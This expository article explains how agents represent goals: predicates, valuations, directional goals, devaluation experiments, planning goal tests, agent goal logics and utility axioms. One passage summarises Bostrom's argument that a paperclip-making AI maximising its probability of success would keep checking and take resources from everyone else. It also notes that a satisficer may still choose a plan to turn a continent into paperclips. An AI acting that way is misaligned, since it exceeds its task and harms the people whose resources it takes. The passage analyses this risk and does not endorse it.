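# How agents represent progress toward goals: goal predicates, valuations and directional goals

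## What it means for an agent to represent a goal

A goal representation is anything inside an agent that stands for what the agent is trying to bring about and guides its choice of actions. The agent may be an animal, a person, a robot or a computer program. Psychologists study goal representations to explain behaviour, while engineers and computer scientists have to build them and use a few standard forms. A goal predicate is a function that returns only "met" or "not met" for a state of the world or a whole history. A valuation is a function that scores states or outcomes by how good they are. A directional goal specifies a direction to move in from the present state, with or without an end point. The same aim can often take any of these forms, but they differ in how much the agent has to work out before it can act.

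### A line of eleven cells

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from reward. In a simple example, eleven cells numbered 0 to 10 lie in a line, and the agent starts at cell 3. The cell it occupies is the *state*, written s. It has two *actions*, a step to the left and a step to the right. Stepping left from cell 0 or right from cell 10 leaves it in place. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state or history. "Always step right" and "toss a coin" are both policies. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that results when the agent follows a policy, such as 3, right, 4, right, 5.

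Entering cell 7 pays 1 and ends the episode. Every other step pays 0. This payment is the *reward*, and because it depends only on the current step, and not on how the agent got there, it is a Markov reward. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses weight for each step of delay. Here it is 0.9. The *return* is the sum of the rewards after discounting:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

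An agent that walks straight from 3 to 7 takes four steps and collects rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0.9³, or 0.729. If it steps left once by mistake, it needs six steps, and the return falls to 0.9⁵, about 0.590.

The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there on under a given policy. Under the best policy, a cell at distance d from cell 7 has the value 0.9^(d−1), which gives 0.729 at the start, cell 3. An agent that chooses each step by coin toss also reaches cell 7 eventually, but the value of cell 3 is only about 0.18 under that policy, and it is 0 for an agent that always steps left.

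Here is the goal of this small agent in three notations, for a few of the cells.

| Cell | Predicate: s = 7 | Value: 0.9^(d−1) | Direction: sign of 7 − s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | false | 0.656 | + (right) |
| 3 | false | 0.729 | + (right) |
| 4 | false | 0.810 | + (right) |
| 6 | false | 1 | + (right) |
| 7 | true | episode over | 0 |
| 8 | false | 1 | − (left) |

Suppose the agent is at cell 3 and has only the predicate. It can tell that it has not finished, but the predicate is also false at cells 2 and 4, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer either step. To choose, the agent needs a model of what each action does, and it has to search by trying sequences of steps in the model until one ends in a cell where the predicate is true. The shortest such sequence is four steps to the right.

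Once the agent has these values, it only needs to search one step ahead. It compares 0.810 on its right with 0.656 on its left and goes right. It doesn't need to know that cell 7 is the target, or even that there is a target. But it must know which cell each action leads to, and it can't choose a direction from 0.729 alone, without the values of the neighboring cells. Someone also had to compute the values beforehand, and they hold only for this line, discount factor and policy.

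The direction requires no lookahead. The difference 7 − 3 is positive, so the agent steps right, provided it knows which action increases s. It would also step right from cell 0 or cell 6, because the sign doesn't include the distance. If each step took effort, the agent couldn't use the sign to decide whether the trip was worth making.

### Stored goals and ascribed goals

An agent with any one of these representations walks from cell 3 to cell 7, and an observer could not tell which one it was using. The observer also could not rule out that the agent has only a list of moves: step right in cells 0 to 6, step left in cells 8 to 10. The observer would reasonably say that an agent with only this list is trying to reach cell 7, even though nothing in the list marks that cell as something wanted.

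Psychologists have long described goals both as something inside the individual and as something an observer attributes to it. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, starts from Austin and Vancouver's definition of goals as "internal representations of desired states". It also adopts their distinction between three perspectives: what an individual is in fact pursuing, whether or not it is aware of it; how the striving feels to the individual; and how an outside observer interprets the behaviour by attributing goals to it. *Intentional policy graphs*, a paper on explaining the behaviour of artificial agents, takes the observer's perspective. It treats a desire as a human observer's hypothesis about the agent, consisting of a set of states and an action to perform in them. In the cooking game Overcooked, for instance, the observer might suppose that the agent wants to use the service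 counter whenever it has soup in hand, and must then check whether the agent's behaviour supports this.

That check matters because a goal can be ascribed to any behaviour. A utility function (a valuation of outcomes that represents what the agent wants) can assign 1 to exactly the history that occurred and 0 to every other history, and the behaviour then maximises utility. By this standard, a stone lying in a field has a goal and is achieving it. An ascribed goal is informative only if it helps predict something the observer has not yet seen, above all what the agent will do when circumstances change.

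A stored goal supports such predictions because the agent's search uses it to choose steps. If someone changes the 7 in the agent's predicate to a 1, the agent searches again with the same model of the line and now steps left from cell 3. The agent with the list has no 7 to change, so it keeps stepping right. The agent with the table of values also keeps stepping right until someone recomputes the table.

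### Devaluation: what a rat does when it no longer wants the pellet

Experimenters can change how much a rat wants an outcome, though they can't directly edit a value in its memory. They then watch whether the rat still works for that outcome. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) illustrates this method, called outcome devaluation, with an experiment that Adams and Dickinson ran in 1981.

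Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, either sugar pellets or grain pellets, and delivered the other kind regardless of what the rats did. They then removed the lever and made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds, until it refused that kind. When they returned the lever, pressing it no longer produced anything. Rats that had learned to refuse the pellets they used to earn pressed less than rats that had learned to refuse the other kind.

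Both groups had been through the same illness, so a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference. No pellets arrived during the test, so the rats could not have learned then that pressing led to something nasty. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever produces this pellet and that this pellet is repulsive. According to *GOALIATH*, Heyes and Dickinson turned these into two criteria for goal-directed action. The agent must show knowledge of how its behaviour relates to the outcome, and it must in some sense want the outcome. In reinforcement learning terms, as Perez and Dickinson describe them, the animal has a model of what its actions lead to and searches it when it needs to act. The agent on the line with a predicate and a model does much the same.

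Habitual behavior should produce the opposite result. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes a habit as a direct association between a situation and a response, with no thought of the outcome in between. Like the agent with the list, a rat that presses out of habit keeps pressing for a pellet it would reject if offered.

Further training can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the main phase, which lasted two days for one group and seven for the other, a press produced a drink only after a varying delay that averaged 30 seconds. Before a test, the mice could drink their fill for 45 minutes, either of the flavour they had worked for, which devalued it, or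 of the other one. Devaluation made the briefly trained mice press much less but had no detectable effect on the overtrained mice. When the experimenters inhibited the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, the overtrained mice became sensitive to devaluation again, which suggests that they had still represented the goal after the habit formed. Bouton reaches a similar view from behaviour alone, since a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can bring goal-directed pressing back. He contrasts this with Perez and Dickinson's model, in which, as he reads it, habit learning erases the capacity for goal-directed pressing.

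But repetition does not always produce a habit. About 360 rewarded presses can be enough when the lever produces food throughout a long session. Yet rats in Bouton's laboratory that could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was on still passed the devaluation test after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. The reward schedule seems to matter a great deal. On a ratio schedule, every press has the same chance of producing food, so faster pressing earns more. On an interval schedule, like the one in the mouse experiment, food takes time to become available again, so pressing beyond a certain rate earns nothing extra. Perez and Dickinson argue that animals learn what an action does from the correlation between how fast they act and how much they get, and ratio schedules keep that correlation strong. Consistent with this, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found in *Maintained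 goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* that their rats remained goal-directed after extended ratio training.

The test is also better at finding goals than at ruling them out. If an animal stops working for an outcome it no longer wants, its behavior is hard to explain unless it represents the outcome. If it keeps working, the devaluation may have failed. *The evaluation of devaluation* makes this argument about a well-known procedure for human participants, and attributes the apparent habits there to shortcomings in how experimenters made the reward less desirable. Even when the devaluation works, a negative result shows only that the outcome's current value does not affect the agent's action. An agent that chooses actions from an out-of-date table of values would also fail the test, even though it has a valuation.

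### The form of a goal and its meaning

Several notations can lead an agent to the same cell, so we need a way to tell when two of them express the same goal. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) borrow one from linguistics, which separates the form of a sentence (its syntax) from its meaning (its semantics). For example, an active sentence and its passive counterpart differ in form but describe the same event. Abel and Ho propose that the numbers in a reward function are likewise part of a goal's form, while the goal's meaning is a preference over policies, which ranks ways of behaving from better to worse.

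A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, so the numbers are not themselves the meaning. If the reward for entering cell 7 rises from 1 to 10, every value on the line becomes ten times as large, but the ranking of policies stays the same. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical theory of utility, to which Abel and Ho appeal, has the same feature, since multiplying all utilities by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the preferences unchanged.

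Rewards determine a preference between sequences only when combined by some rule. For example, the rewards 2, −1, 0, 4 add up to 5, and the rewards 4, 0, 0, 0.5 add up to 4.5, so simple addition ranks the first sequence higher. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are about 4.02 and 4.36, so the second ranks higher. The rule for adding up rewards over time, and for averaging over chance, is therefore as much a part of the goal as the rewards are.

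By this standard, the three notations for the line are not quite equivalent, because they give the same best behaviour but can rank other policies differently. The agent that tosses a coin at every step eventually reaches cell 7 with probability 1, so if all that counts is that "s = 7" comes true at some point, its policy is as good as walking straight there. Its value, however, is much lower, at 0.18 compared with 0.729. This difference in ranking disappears if we consider only policies that assign one fixed action to each cell, since from cell 3 such a policy either goes straight to cell 7 or never arrives. The sign of 7 − s gives the best action in every cell but, without some further rule, doesn't determine how to rank policies that depart from it.

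Goals that mean nearly the same thing may also differ a good deal in how an agent can use them. In Abel and Ho's example, wanting to eat out less is close to wanting to cook at home more, but the second is probably the better starting point for a plan, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. Abel and Ho compare eleven "goal languages" by what each lets an agent compute and what it can express. They treat one kind of reward shaping, which adds a reward for progress, as a change of form that leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

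A goal may mean more than a preference over policies. If we swap the effects of the two actions, so that "left" moves the agent right, the predicate "s = 7" favours the opposite policy. Yet most people would say that the agent still has the same goal in a different world. Abel and Ho's criterion therefore works best for a fixed world, and they expect the question of what goals represent to have several reasonable answers.

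### Combining goals and combining behaviours

Agents can combine goals. Someone who wants to run a marathon and also wants to avoid injury can want to run a marathon without injury, and will train accordingly. Abel and Ho use an example of a rat and some cheese to show why blending the behaviours suited to each goal does not give the same result.

In one situation the rat's goal, A, is to reach a big yellow cheese and a small blue one. In another its goal, B, is to reach the big cheese and a small pink one. Each goal has its own best route. Averaging the two routes may take the rat straight to the big cheese, so that it misses both small ones. If the goals are combined first, the rat has to reach all three cheeses, and the best route for that is a different one. So the blend of two behaviours that are each rational for their own goal is not rational for the combined goal. Abel and Ho write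 this as π\*_A ⊕ π\*_B ≠ π\*_(A⊕B), where π\* stands for the best policy for a goal and ⊕ for combination.

The line of cells is an even simpler example. Let A be "visit cell 1" and B "visit cell 7". At cell 3 the best policy for A steps left and the best policy for B steps right, so the average of the two is to stand still. Tossing a coin between them at each step does somewhat better. The agent then reaches cell 1 before cell 7 with probability (7 − 3)/(7 − 1) = 2/3. Otherwise it reaches cell 7 first, which ends the episode with cell 1 unvisited. An agent that first combines the goals into "visit cell 1 and cell 7" can work out that it must visit cell 7 last. It takes two steps left and six steps right, and succeeds every time. On the way back it steps right at cell 3, where it had earlier stepped left. No policy that assigns one fixed action to each cell could do that, because the agent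 has to remember whether it has already visited cell 1.

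## Goal predicates: conditions that are met or not met

A goal predicate on states, such as "s = 7" on the line of cells, is a function g: S → {0, 1}, where S is the set of possible states and 1 means "met". Every such function picks out the set of states that meet the goal, and every set of states defines such a function, so a goal condition and a goal set are two notations for the same thing.

Some goals depend on more than the present state. A predicate on histories, G: H → {0, 1}, gives one answer for a whole sequence of states and actions. A single state predicate can produce several history predicates, because it can hold at the end of a history, at some point in it, or throughout. Suppose that entering cell 7 no longer ended the episode. An agent that walked from cell 3 through cell 7 to cell 8 and stayed there would have achieved "be in cell 7 at some point" but not "be in cell 7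 at the end". Other history predicates concern order, such as "visit cell 1 before cell 7", and can't be evaluated from the agent's final cell alone.

### The goal test in classical planning

Classical planning, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions leading to a goal, uses the "at the end" reading. STRIPS, a planner that Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971, represents a state as a collection of facts. It describes each action by the facts that must hold beforehand, the facts the action adds and the facts it deletes. PDDL, a language that planning researchers introduced in 1998 so that they could share problems, keeps this scheme. A goal for a table with toy blocks on it looks like this:

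`(:goal (and (on A B) (on B C)))`

The goal test checks whether the current collection contains both facts, A on B and B on C. Nothing else about the state affects the result, including where block D is.

Because the goal is an explicit formula, a planner can also work backwards from it. Only stacking A on B adds the fact "A on B", so that action must be in the plan, and its preconditions become new conditions to bring about. The planner also finds that it has to put B on C first, since it can't lift B with A on top. In *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, Haddawy and Hanks (1998) trace much of the power of classical planning to this matching of goals with actions. Of the 67 papers with planning algorithms they looked at from three conferences in the 1990s, 55 defined success simply as a goal formula that holds when the plan ends.

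### Achievement goals and maintenance goals

A program that runs for months also has to decide when to take up a goal, when to set it aside and when to give it up. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) defines a goal as a representation of the histories that an agent prefers and has chosen to put effort into bringing about. The definition includes effort because a software tester can also write down the histories that a program ought to produce without giving the program a goal.

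Most work on such agents deals with achievement goals, such as getting a floor clean, and some deals with maintenance goals, such as keeping a battery charged. Both can be written in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. If φ is a state predicate, an achievement goal has the form ◇φ, which means that φ is true now or at some later time, and a maintenance goal has the form □φ, which means that φ is true now and at every later time.

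Strict maintenance is hard to program, because the agent has to foresee threats to φ and sometimes refrain from an action that would endanger it. It is easier to build an agent that waits until φ becomes false and then restores it. The formula for this reactive kind of maintenance is

□(¬φ → ◇φ)

If φ is "the battery is above 20 per cent", the formula means "at every moment, if the battery is not above 20 per cent, then at some later moment it will be". This is a weak condition because it sets no time limit for recharging. A robot would satisfy it even if it alternated forever between a year with a flat battery and a minute with a charged one.

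van Riemsdijk and colleagues also specify what the agent does with each kind of goal. A newly adopted goal is suspended until the agent activates it, and the agent makes plans only for active goals. An achievement goal comes with a success condition and a failure condition, and the agent drops the goal as soon as it believes that either holds, even halfway through a plan. A reactive maintenance goal has no condition for dropping. The agent activates it when it believes φ to be false, and suspends it again once a plan has run to its end and φ is true.

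This difference follows from the formulas. Once φ has been true, ◇φ is permanently satisfied. But no finite history can establish □φ, because φ could still become false later. So an agent can finish an achievement goal but not a maintenance goal. A programmer can give a maintenance goal an endpoint by adding a second condition, ψ, so that the agent keeps φ true until ψ becomes true, as a guard watches a door until the relief arrives. *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, by Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, later extended the framework to more kinds of goal, each written as a temporal-logic formula.

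### When a plan fails but the goal doesn't

Many early agent platforms had no goal predicates. They treated a goal as an event that triggers a stored plan, or as a procedure to run. In *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (2002), Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues accept that this lets an agent act without long deliberation, but object that an agent can't check whether a procedure worked if it doesn't know what the procedure is for. They propose the construct Goal(s, P, f), which means "achieve s using the set of plans P, and fail if f becomes true". The conditions s and f are predicates on the agent's beliefs and can't both be true.

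Their example is a hungry cat that knows there is food on the table. It plans to jump onto a chair and from there to the table, but once it is on the chair, someone moves the chair out of reach of the table. The plan has failed, but the cat is still hungry and there is still food, so it plans instead to jump to a shelf, walk along it and leap down. It happens to find food on the shelf and abandons the rest of the plan, because its goal was to reach food. If the person had moved the food instead of the chair, the cat would have carried out its first plan in full and reached an empty table without achieving its goal.

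An agent with only the procedure would give up when the chair moved, walk past the food on the shelf, and count the empty table as a success. An agent with the two predicates stops pursuing the goal when s or f becomes true, and only then. If s is true at the start, it does nothing. If it finishes its plan and neither is true, it tries again from where it is.

The choice of f determines how stubborn the agent is. If f can never become true, the agent never gives up. By default, Winikoff and colleagues let f stand for "s has become impossible", so the cat gives up when there is no food anywhere.

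### And, or, not

Predicates combine by ordinary logic. "And" gives the states that two goal sets share, "or" gives the states in either set, and "not" gives the states outside a set. Timing also matters, because an agent can visit cell 1 and cell 7 at different times but can't be in both at once. In symbols, ◇a and ◇b can both be true when ◇(a ∧ b) is false. The agent language GOAL uses this to let an agent hold both p and not-p as goals and achieve them one after the other. Winikoff and colleagues instead require an agent's goals to be consistent, so that the cat does not set off for the table and the shelf at the same time.

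Negating an achievement goal gives a maintenance goal, and vice versa. For example, to make sure that φ never becomes true, an agent has to keep "not φ" true throughout.

### Target sets seen from outside

A set of goal states can also describe a system that stores no goal. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. A ball in a valley is an optimising system because it rolls to the bottom wherever we release it. A building site with its builders is also one, because if someone removes a few walls overnight, the builders put them back. A satellite is not an optimising system, because it does not return to its orbit after we nudge it out. The stone in the field is not one either, whatever goal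 an observer ascribes to it, because it does not return to its old place if someone moves it.

In Flint's account, optimisation is a matter of degree. If we add a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, the target set stays the same, but a barrier across the slope no longer stops the ball, because the robot lifts it over. The new system withstands more kinds of disturbance and so optimises more strongly. It is also easier to redirect, because a tiny change to the robot's memory can send the ball somewhere else, whereas a tiny change to the valley alone generally would not.

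One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with the guess x = 1 and repeatedly moves x a small step downhill on the curve (x² − 2)², which is lowest where x² = 2. Flint points out that someone could overwrite the guess while the program is running and it would still arrive at 1.414. This is true for moderate positive numbers, but the range of guesses that work is smaller than the essay suggests. If we overwrite the guess with −1, the program settles at −1.414, and if we overwrite it with 30, each step overshoots further than the last. If we overwrite it with exactly 0, where the curve is flat, the program stops with a wrong answer, because its stopping test checks whether the slope is almost zero and not whether x² is close to 2.

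The definition does not specify how small the target set must be, or how to measure its size when there are infinitely many configurations. Another limitation, which applies to any set of goal states, is that a configuration just outside the target counts no more than one far from it.

### Better and worse ways to succeed

A goal predicate treats all successes as equally good and all failures as equally bad. Haddawy and Hanks list everyday requests that don't fit this scheme. Someone might ask for three books from the library, and for the other two if one is out on loan. Under the predicate "bring all three", bringing two is as bad as bringing none. Someone else might want a job done by noon but not mind much if it is slightly late, or want errands run with as little fuel as possible.

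An agent can achieve its goal and still end up worse off than if it had failed. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) gives the example of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey might get good bananas or bad ones, soon or after a long wait, and it might slip on a peel on the way. Many outcomes with bananas are worse for it than many outcomes without. But if having bananas is the only standard, a monkey that ignores everything else is perfectly rational.

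An agent that cannot be sure of success might choose the plan most likely to make G true. Haddawy and Hanks ask when this is also the plan with the highest expected utility, and their answer is that the two always agree only if utility takes just two values. Let every history in which the goal holds at the end have utility u₁, and every other history the lower utility u₀. The expected utility of a plan is then

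u₀ + (u₁ − u₀) · P(G)

which is higher whenever P(G) is higher. The match breaks down as soon as one success is worth more than another. Suppose that a good success is worth 10, a mediocre one 6 and a failure 0. An 80 per cent chance of the good success has an expected utility of 8, and a 90 per cent chance of the mediocre one has an expected utility of 5.4. The second plan is more likely to succeed, and it is clearly the worse choice.

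### Goals as preferences, other things being equal

Wellman and Doyle keep the predicate but change what it means to have one as a goal. They define γ as a goal if any outcome with γ is at least as good as the outcome without γ that is the same in every other respect. So the monkey prefers bananas to no bananas when the wait and the number of falls are the same. The goal doesn't determine whether bananas after a long wait are better than no bananas and no wait.

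This avoids the absurd claim that every success beats every failure, but it leaves many outcomes unranked. If an agent has two goals, A and B, then achieving both is at least as good as achieving only one, which is at least as good as achieving neither. But achieving only A and achieving only B are not ranked against each other. To choose between them, the agent needs to know how much each goal matters, and the predicates don't contain that information. For this reason, Wellman and Doyle treat goals as a useful approximation to an agent's preferences, which they regard as more fundamental.

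Whether a condition counts as a goal, other things being equal, also depends on how we describe the other things. Suppose someone likes wearing a raincoat in the rain and dislikes wearing one otherwise. If we describe outcomes by whether the coat is on and whether the person is out in the rain, wearing the coat is not a goal, because it makes things worse when the person is not in the rain. But Wellman and Doyle describe the same outcomes in another way, so that no two outcomes out of the rain differ only in the coat. The only comparisons left are in the rain, so wearing the coat becomes a goal. Wellman and Doyle suggest avoiding this problem by naming what the person really wants, which is to stay dry.

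The definition also casts doubt on the standard planning step of splitting the goal "A and B" into two subgoals, A and B. Wellman and Doyle show that A and B can be desirable together without either being desirable alone. In an example from Haddawy and Hanks, a truck must be fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m., and loading it may be worth nothing if it has no fuel.

### Degrees of satisfaction

Haddawy and Hanks add the missing rankings directly. Each goal gets its own utility function, which measures how fully and how promptly the agent has achieved it, and a further function covers resources such as time and fuel. In the simplest case the utility of a history c is a weighted sum,

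U(c) = k₁U₁(c) + … + kₙUₙ(c) + k_R U_R(c)

where U₁ to Uₙ belong to the n goals, U_R to the resources, and the weights k show how much of one the agent would give up for another. The truck's fuel and load have to form a single goal here, because the sum assumes that the worth of achieving one goal doesn't depend on the others.

One of their examples is a goal of delivering tomatoes to a warehouse, at up to ten tons an hour. Deliveries from 8 a.m. to noon count equally, later ones count for steadily less, and those after midnight count for nothing. The weights are 1/10 for each of the five hourly points from 8 a.m. to noon, then fall from 12/156 at 1 p.m. to 1/156 at midnight. A full load therefore adds 0.1 to the score at 9 a.m. but only about 0.006 at midnight.

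Someone has to supply all these weights, which is much more work than writing down a condition. But the agent can then rank any two histories, and the planner still has explicit goals to work backwards from. *Utility-Directed Planning* describes a planner of this kind that handles partly satisfied goals, resource costs and soft deadlines.

A smaller fix is to keep the yes-or-no goal and add a measure of progress. *Towards Reasoning with Partial Goal Satisfaction in Intelligent Agents* (van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith, 2012) gives each goal a progress metric, such as the number of people brought to safety, and a completion value on that metric. The function φ(s) gives the agent's progress in state s, and φ̂(s, m) gives an upper bound on the progress it could reach from s with means m, such as a particular plan or team. The agent has achieved the goal when φ(s) is at least the completion value.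 If φ̂(s, m) is below the completion value, the agent knows it can't achieve the goal with those means.

They illustrate this with a chemical accident in which a team must block three roads, evacuate two houses and search a forest before dark. With only a predicate for "forest searched", the team would not learn until nightfall that it had failed. With the progress measure and the upper bound, the commander can see in the afternoon that the team won't finish, and can ask headquarters for help or settle for a less thorough search, since every person found is a gain. But the team will carry on with a hopeless task if the estimated upper bound is too high, and give up a feasible one if it is too low.

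The choice of metric matters at least as much. For the forest search, van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith suggest time as one possible metric, with two hours of searching as the completion value. A team could reach that value by walking up and down the same path.

### Does a predicate make an agent stop?

Whether an agent stops once it has succeeded depends on its beliefs and its program, not only on whether it has a yes-or-no goal or a score to maximise. The hungry cat stops because it believes without any doubt that it has reached food, and its program ends the pursuit as soon as it has that belief. An agent that holds beliefs with some probability may never be certain enough to stop.

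Suppose the agent on the line has an unreliable position sensor and puts the probability that it is in cell 7 at 0.99. Just looking at the sensor again doesn't make it more likely that the agent is there, but looking again and correcting its position whenever it seems to have missed might raise its chance of ending up in cell 7 to 0.999. An agent that maximises the probability of success will therefore look again. It will then do the same to reach 0.9999, and if looking has no drawback, it never has a reason to stop.

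A small penalty for each look would stop the agent. If each look removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, the first adds 0.009 to the probability of success and the second adds 0.0009. If each look also lowers utility by 0.001 on the same scale, the agent looks once and then stops. But the two-valued utility function includes no such penalty, so success after one look and success after a million looks are equally good. The agent keeps looking because the function does not rank successes, which was also the problem for the monkey and the errand-runner.

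Bostrom makes a version of this argument about a superintelligent machine in *Superintelligence* (2014). If the machine's goal is to make at least a million paperclips, it will make them and count them. But a reasonable agent never assigns zero probability to having miscounted, so the machine keeps making more to be safe. If the goal is exactly a million, it can keep checking the count, using whatever resources would make the check more reliable. Bostrom worries that it would take these resources from everyone else.

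The argument is sound for an agent that maximises the probability that its goal is met, penalises nothing and always has some action left that improves its chances. The last condition can fail. If every further check might knock the agent out of cell 7, even a maximiser does best to stand still at some point. But that depends on the agent's environment, so a designer could hardly rely on it.

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) describes a different way of choosing. People can't compare every option, so they set a level that would be good enough and take the first option that reaches it. Someone selling a house, for instance, sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer at or above it. Simon later called this satisficing. Wellman and Doyle describe Simon's goals as thresholds of this kind, which mark a satisfactory level of utility rather than the highest one. An agent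 that accepts any plan with at least a 0.99 chance of success is satisfied in cell 7 and doesn't need to look again.

But satisficing doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent will choose. Although it removes the agent's reason to prefer extreme plans, it doesn't give the agent a reason to avoid them. A plan to make a million paperclips in a factory may pass the threshold of 0.99, and so may a plan to turn a continent into paperclips. The satisficer takes whichever it thinks of first. Bostrom raises this difficulty too, noting that a plan that maximises the probability of success is also good enough.

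It is also unclear how the threshold should be set. If no plan reaches 0.99, a fixed threshold gives the agent no basis for choosing, even between a plan with a 0.9 chance and one with a 0.1 chance. Simon proposed that the threshold falls when good options are hard to find and rises when they are easy to find. That seems sensible for someone selling a house, but a very capable agent finds good plans easily, so its threshold would keep rising and it would behave more and more like a maximiser.

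Wellman and Doyle would keep utility as the standard and treat satisficing as a procedure for agents with limited time to think. On that view, the agent should stop looking for a better plan when the expected improvement is worth less than the effort of finding it. This gives a principled threshold only to an agent whose utility function already counts effort as a loss, and so ranks a success that took less effort above one that took more.

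## Valuations: scoring states and outcomes

Unlike a goal predicate, a valuation can rank success after one look at the sensor higher than success after a million looks. Writers on choice and learning use "value" for at least four things, and an agent may have one without the others.

### Four things called "value"

A chess player who would rather win than draw, and rather draw than lose, has a *preference order*. A preference order shows which of any two outcomes is better, or that they are tied, but not how far apart they are.

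A *utility function* also represents how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose Anna and Ben both rank the outcomes in the order just described, but Anna needs only a draw to win the tournament, while Ben needs a win. On a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, a draw might be worth 0.95 to Anna and 0.05 to Ben, so Anna will avoid risks that Ben will take.

A *reward* is a number assigned to a single step. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) describes a common choice for a chess program: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Every move before the end of the game gets a reward of 0.

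A *value function* scores each position by its expected return, as the earlier table did for cells on the line. When a player has a forced checkmate in three moves, the reward so far is 0, but the value is close to 1 if the player will find the moves, and lower for a beginner who may miss them. The beginner may want to win just as much, so the two players can have the same utility function but different value functions.

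It matters which of these we mean, because adding 1 to every utility leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, but adding 1 to the reward for every step on the line of cells changes the best policy. An agent at cell 3 then gets a return of about 4.17 for walking straight to cell 7, where the episode ends, but a return of 10 for wandering forever without entering cell 7.

### From a ranking to a utility function

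An agent that knows what each action will lead to needs only a ranking of outcomes, because it can pick the action with the highest-ranked one. When the agent is uncertain, a ranking may not be enough to determine the best action. A reader's comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post about how to quantify optimisation, gives an example with five outcomes, from A (the worst) to E (the best). The first action leads to B with probability 0.3 and to D with probability 0.7. The second leads to A with probability 0.4 and to E with probability 0.6. If the outcomes are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both actions have an expected value of 2.4. If E is worth 5 instead, the second action is better, and if E is worth 3.5, the first is better, even though the ranking of outcomes is the same in all three cases.

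In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's choices determine such numbers. Their theorem is about preferences between *lotteries*, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N.
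- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. This rules out outcomes that are infinitely good or bad.
- Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers "L with probability p, otherwise N" to "M with probability p, otherwise N", for any N and any p above zero.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

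p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) > q₁u(x₁) + … + qₙu(xₙ)

where L gives outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ and M gives it with probability qᵢ. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, separate what the axioms contribute. Completeness, transitivity and continuity already give every lottery some score. Independence makes that score an average of the utilities of the outcomes.

The utilities come from the agent's own choices. Let b be the best outcome and w the worst. By continuity, for every outcome x there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having x for certain and having b with probability p and w otherwise. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) point out in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* that the utility of x is this p. Suppose a third player, Clara, is indifferent between a certain draw and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance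 of winning and a 40 per cent chance of losing. Then a draw has utility 0.6 for her.

Suppose we offer Clara a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of a draw, 25 per cent of a win and 25 per cent of a loss. By independence, we can replace the draw with the gamble she likes equally well. She then wins with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55 and otherwise loses. We can reduce any lottery in the same way to a chance of getting b rather than w. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

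Giving the worst outcome 0 and the best outcome 1 was arbitrary. We could have used 32 and 212, as Fahrenheit does for the freezing and boiling points of water. If u represents the agent's preferences, then so does au + c for any positive number a and any number c, and no other function does. These changes of scale preserve the ratios between differences, so for Clara the step from a loss to a draw is always one and a half times as large as the step from a draw to a win. Squaring her utilities would keep the order of the outcomes but change this ratio. A draw would then score 0.36 and an even chance of winning or losing would score 0.5, so the gamble would rank above the draw, even though Clara refuses it.

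People's preferences do not always satisfy the axioms. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a guaranteed million to a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. No utility function allows both choices. The first preference requires 0.11u(1) to be greater than 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), and the second requires it to be smaller. Some theorists regard this pattern of choices as a mistake that people should correct, while others regard it as a reason to give up the independence axiom.

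### Measuring optimisation with an order

Some questions about an agent need only its preference order. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes to measure how strongly a process steers the world by the size of the target it hits. We count the outcomes that are at least as good, in the process's own order, as the outcome it achieved. Then we divide by the number of all possible outcomes and convert the fraction into bits:

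OP(x) = −log₂(outcomes at least as good as x ÷ all outcomes)

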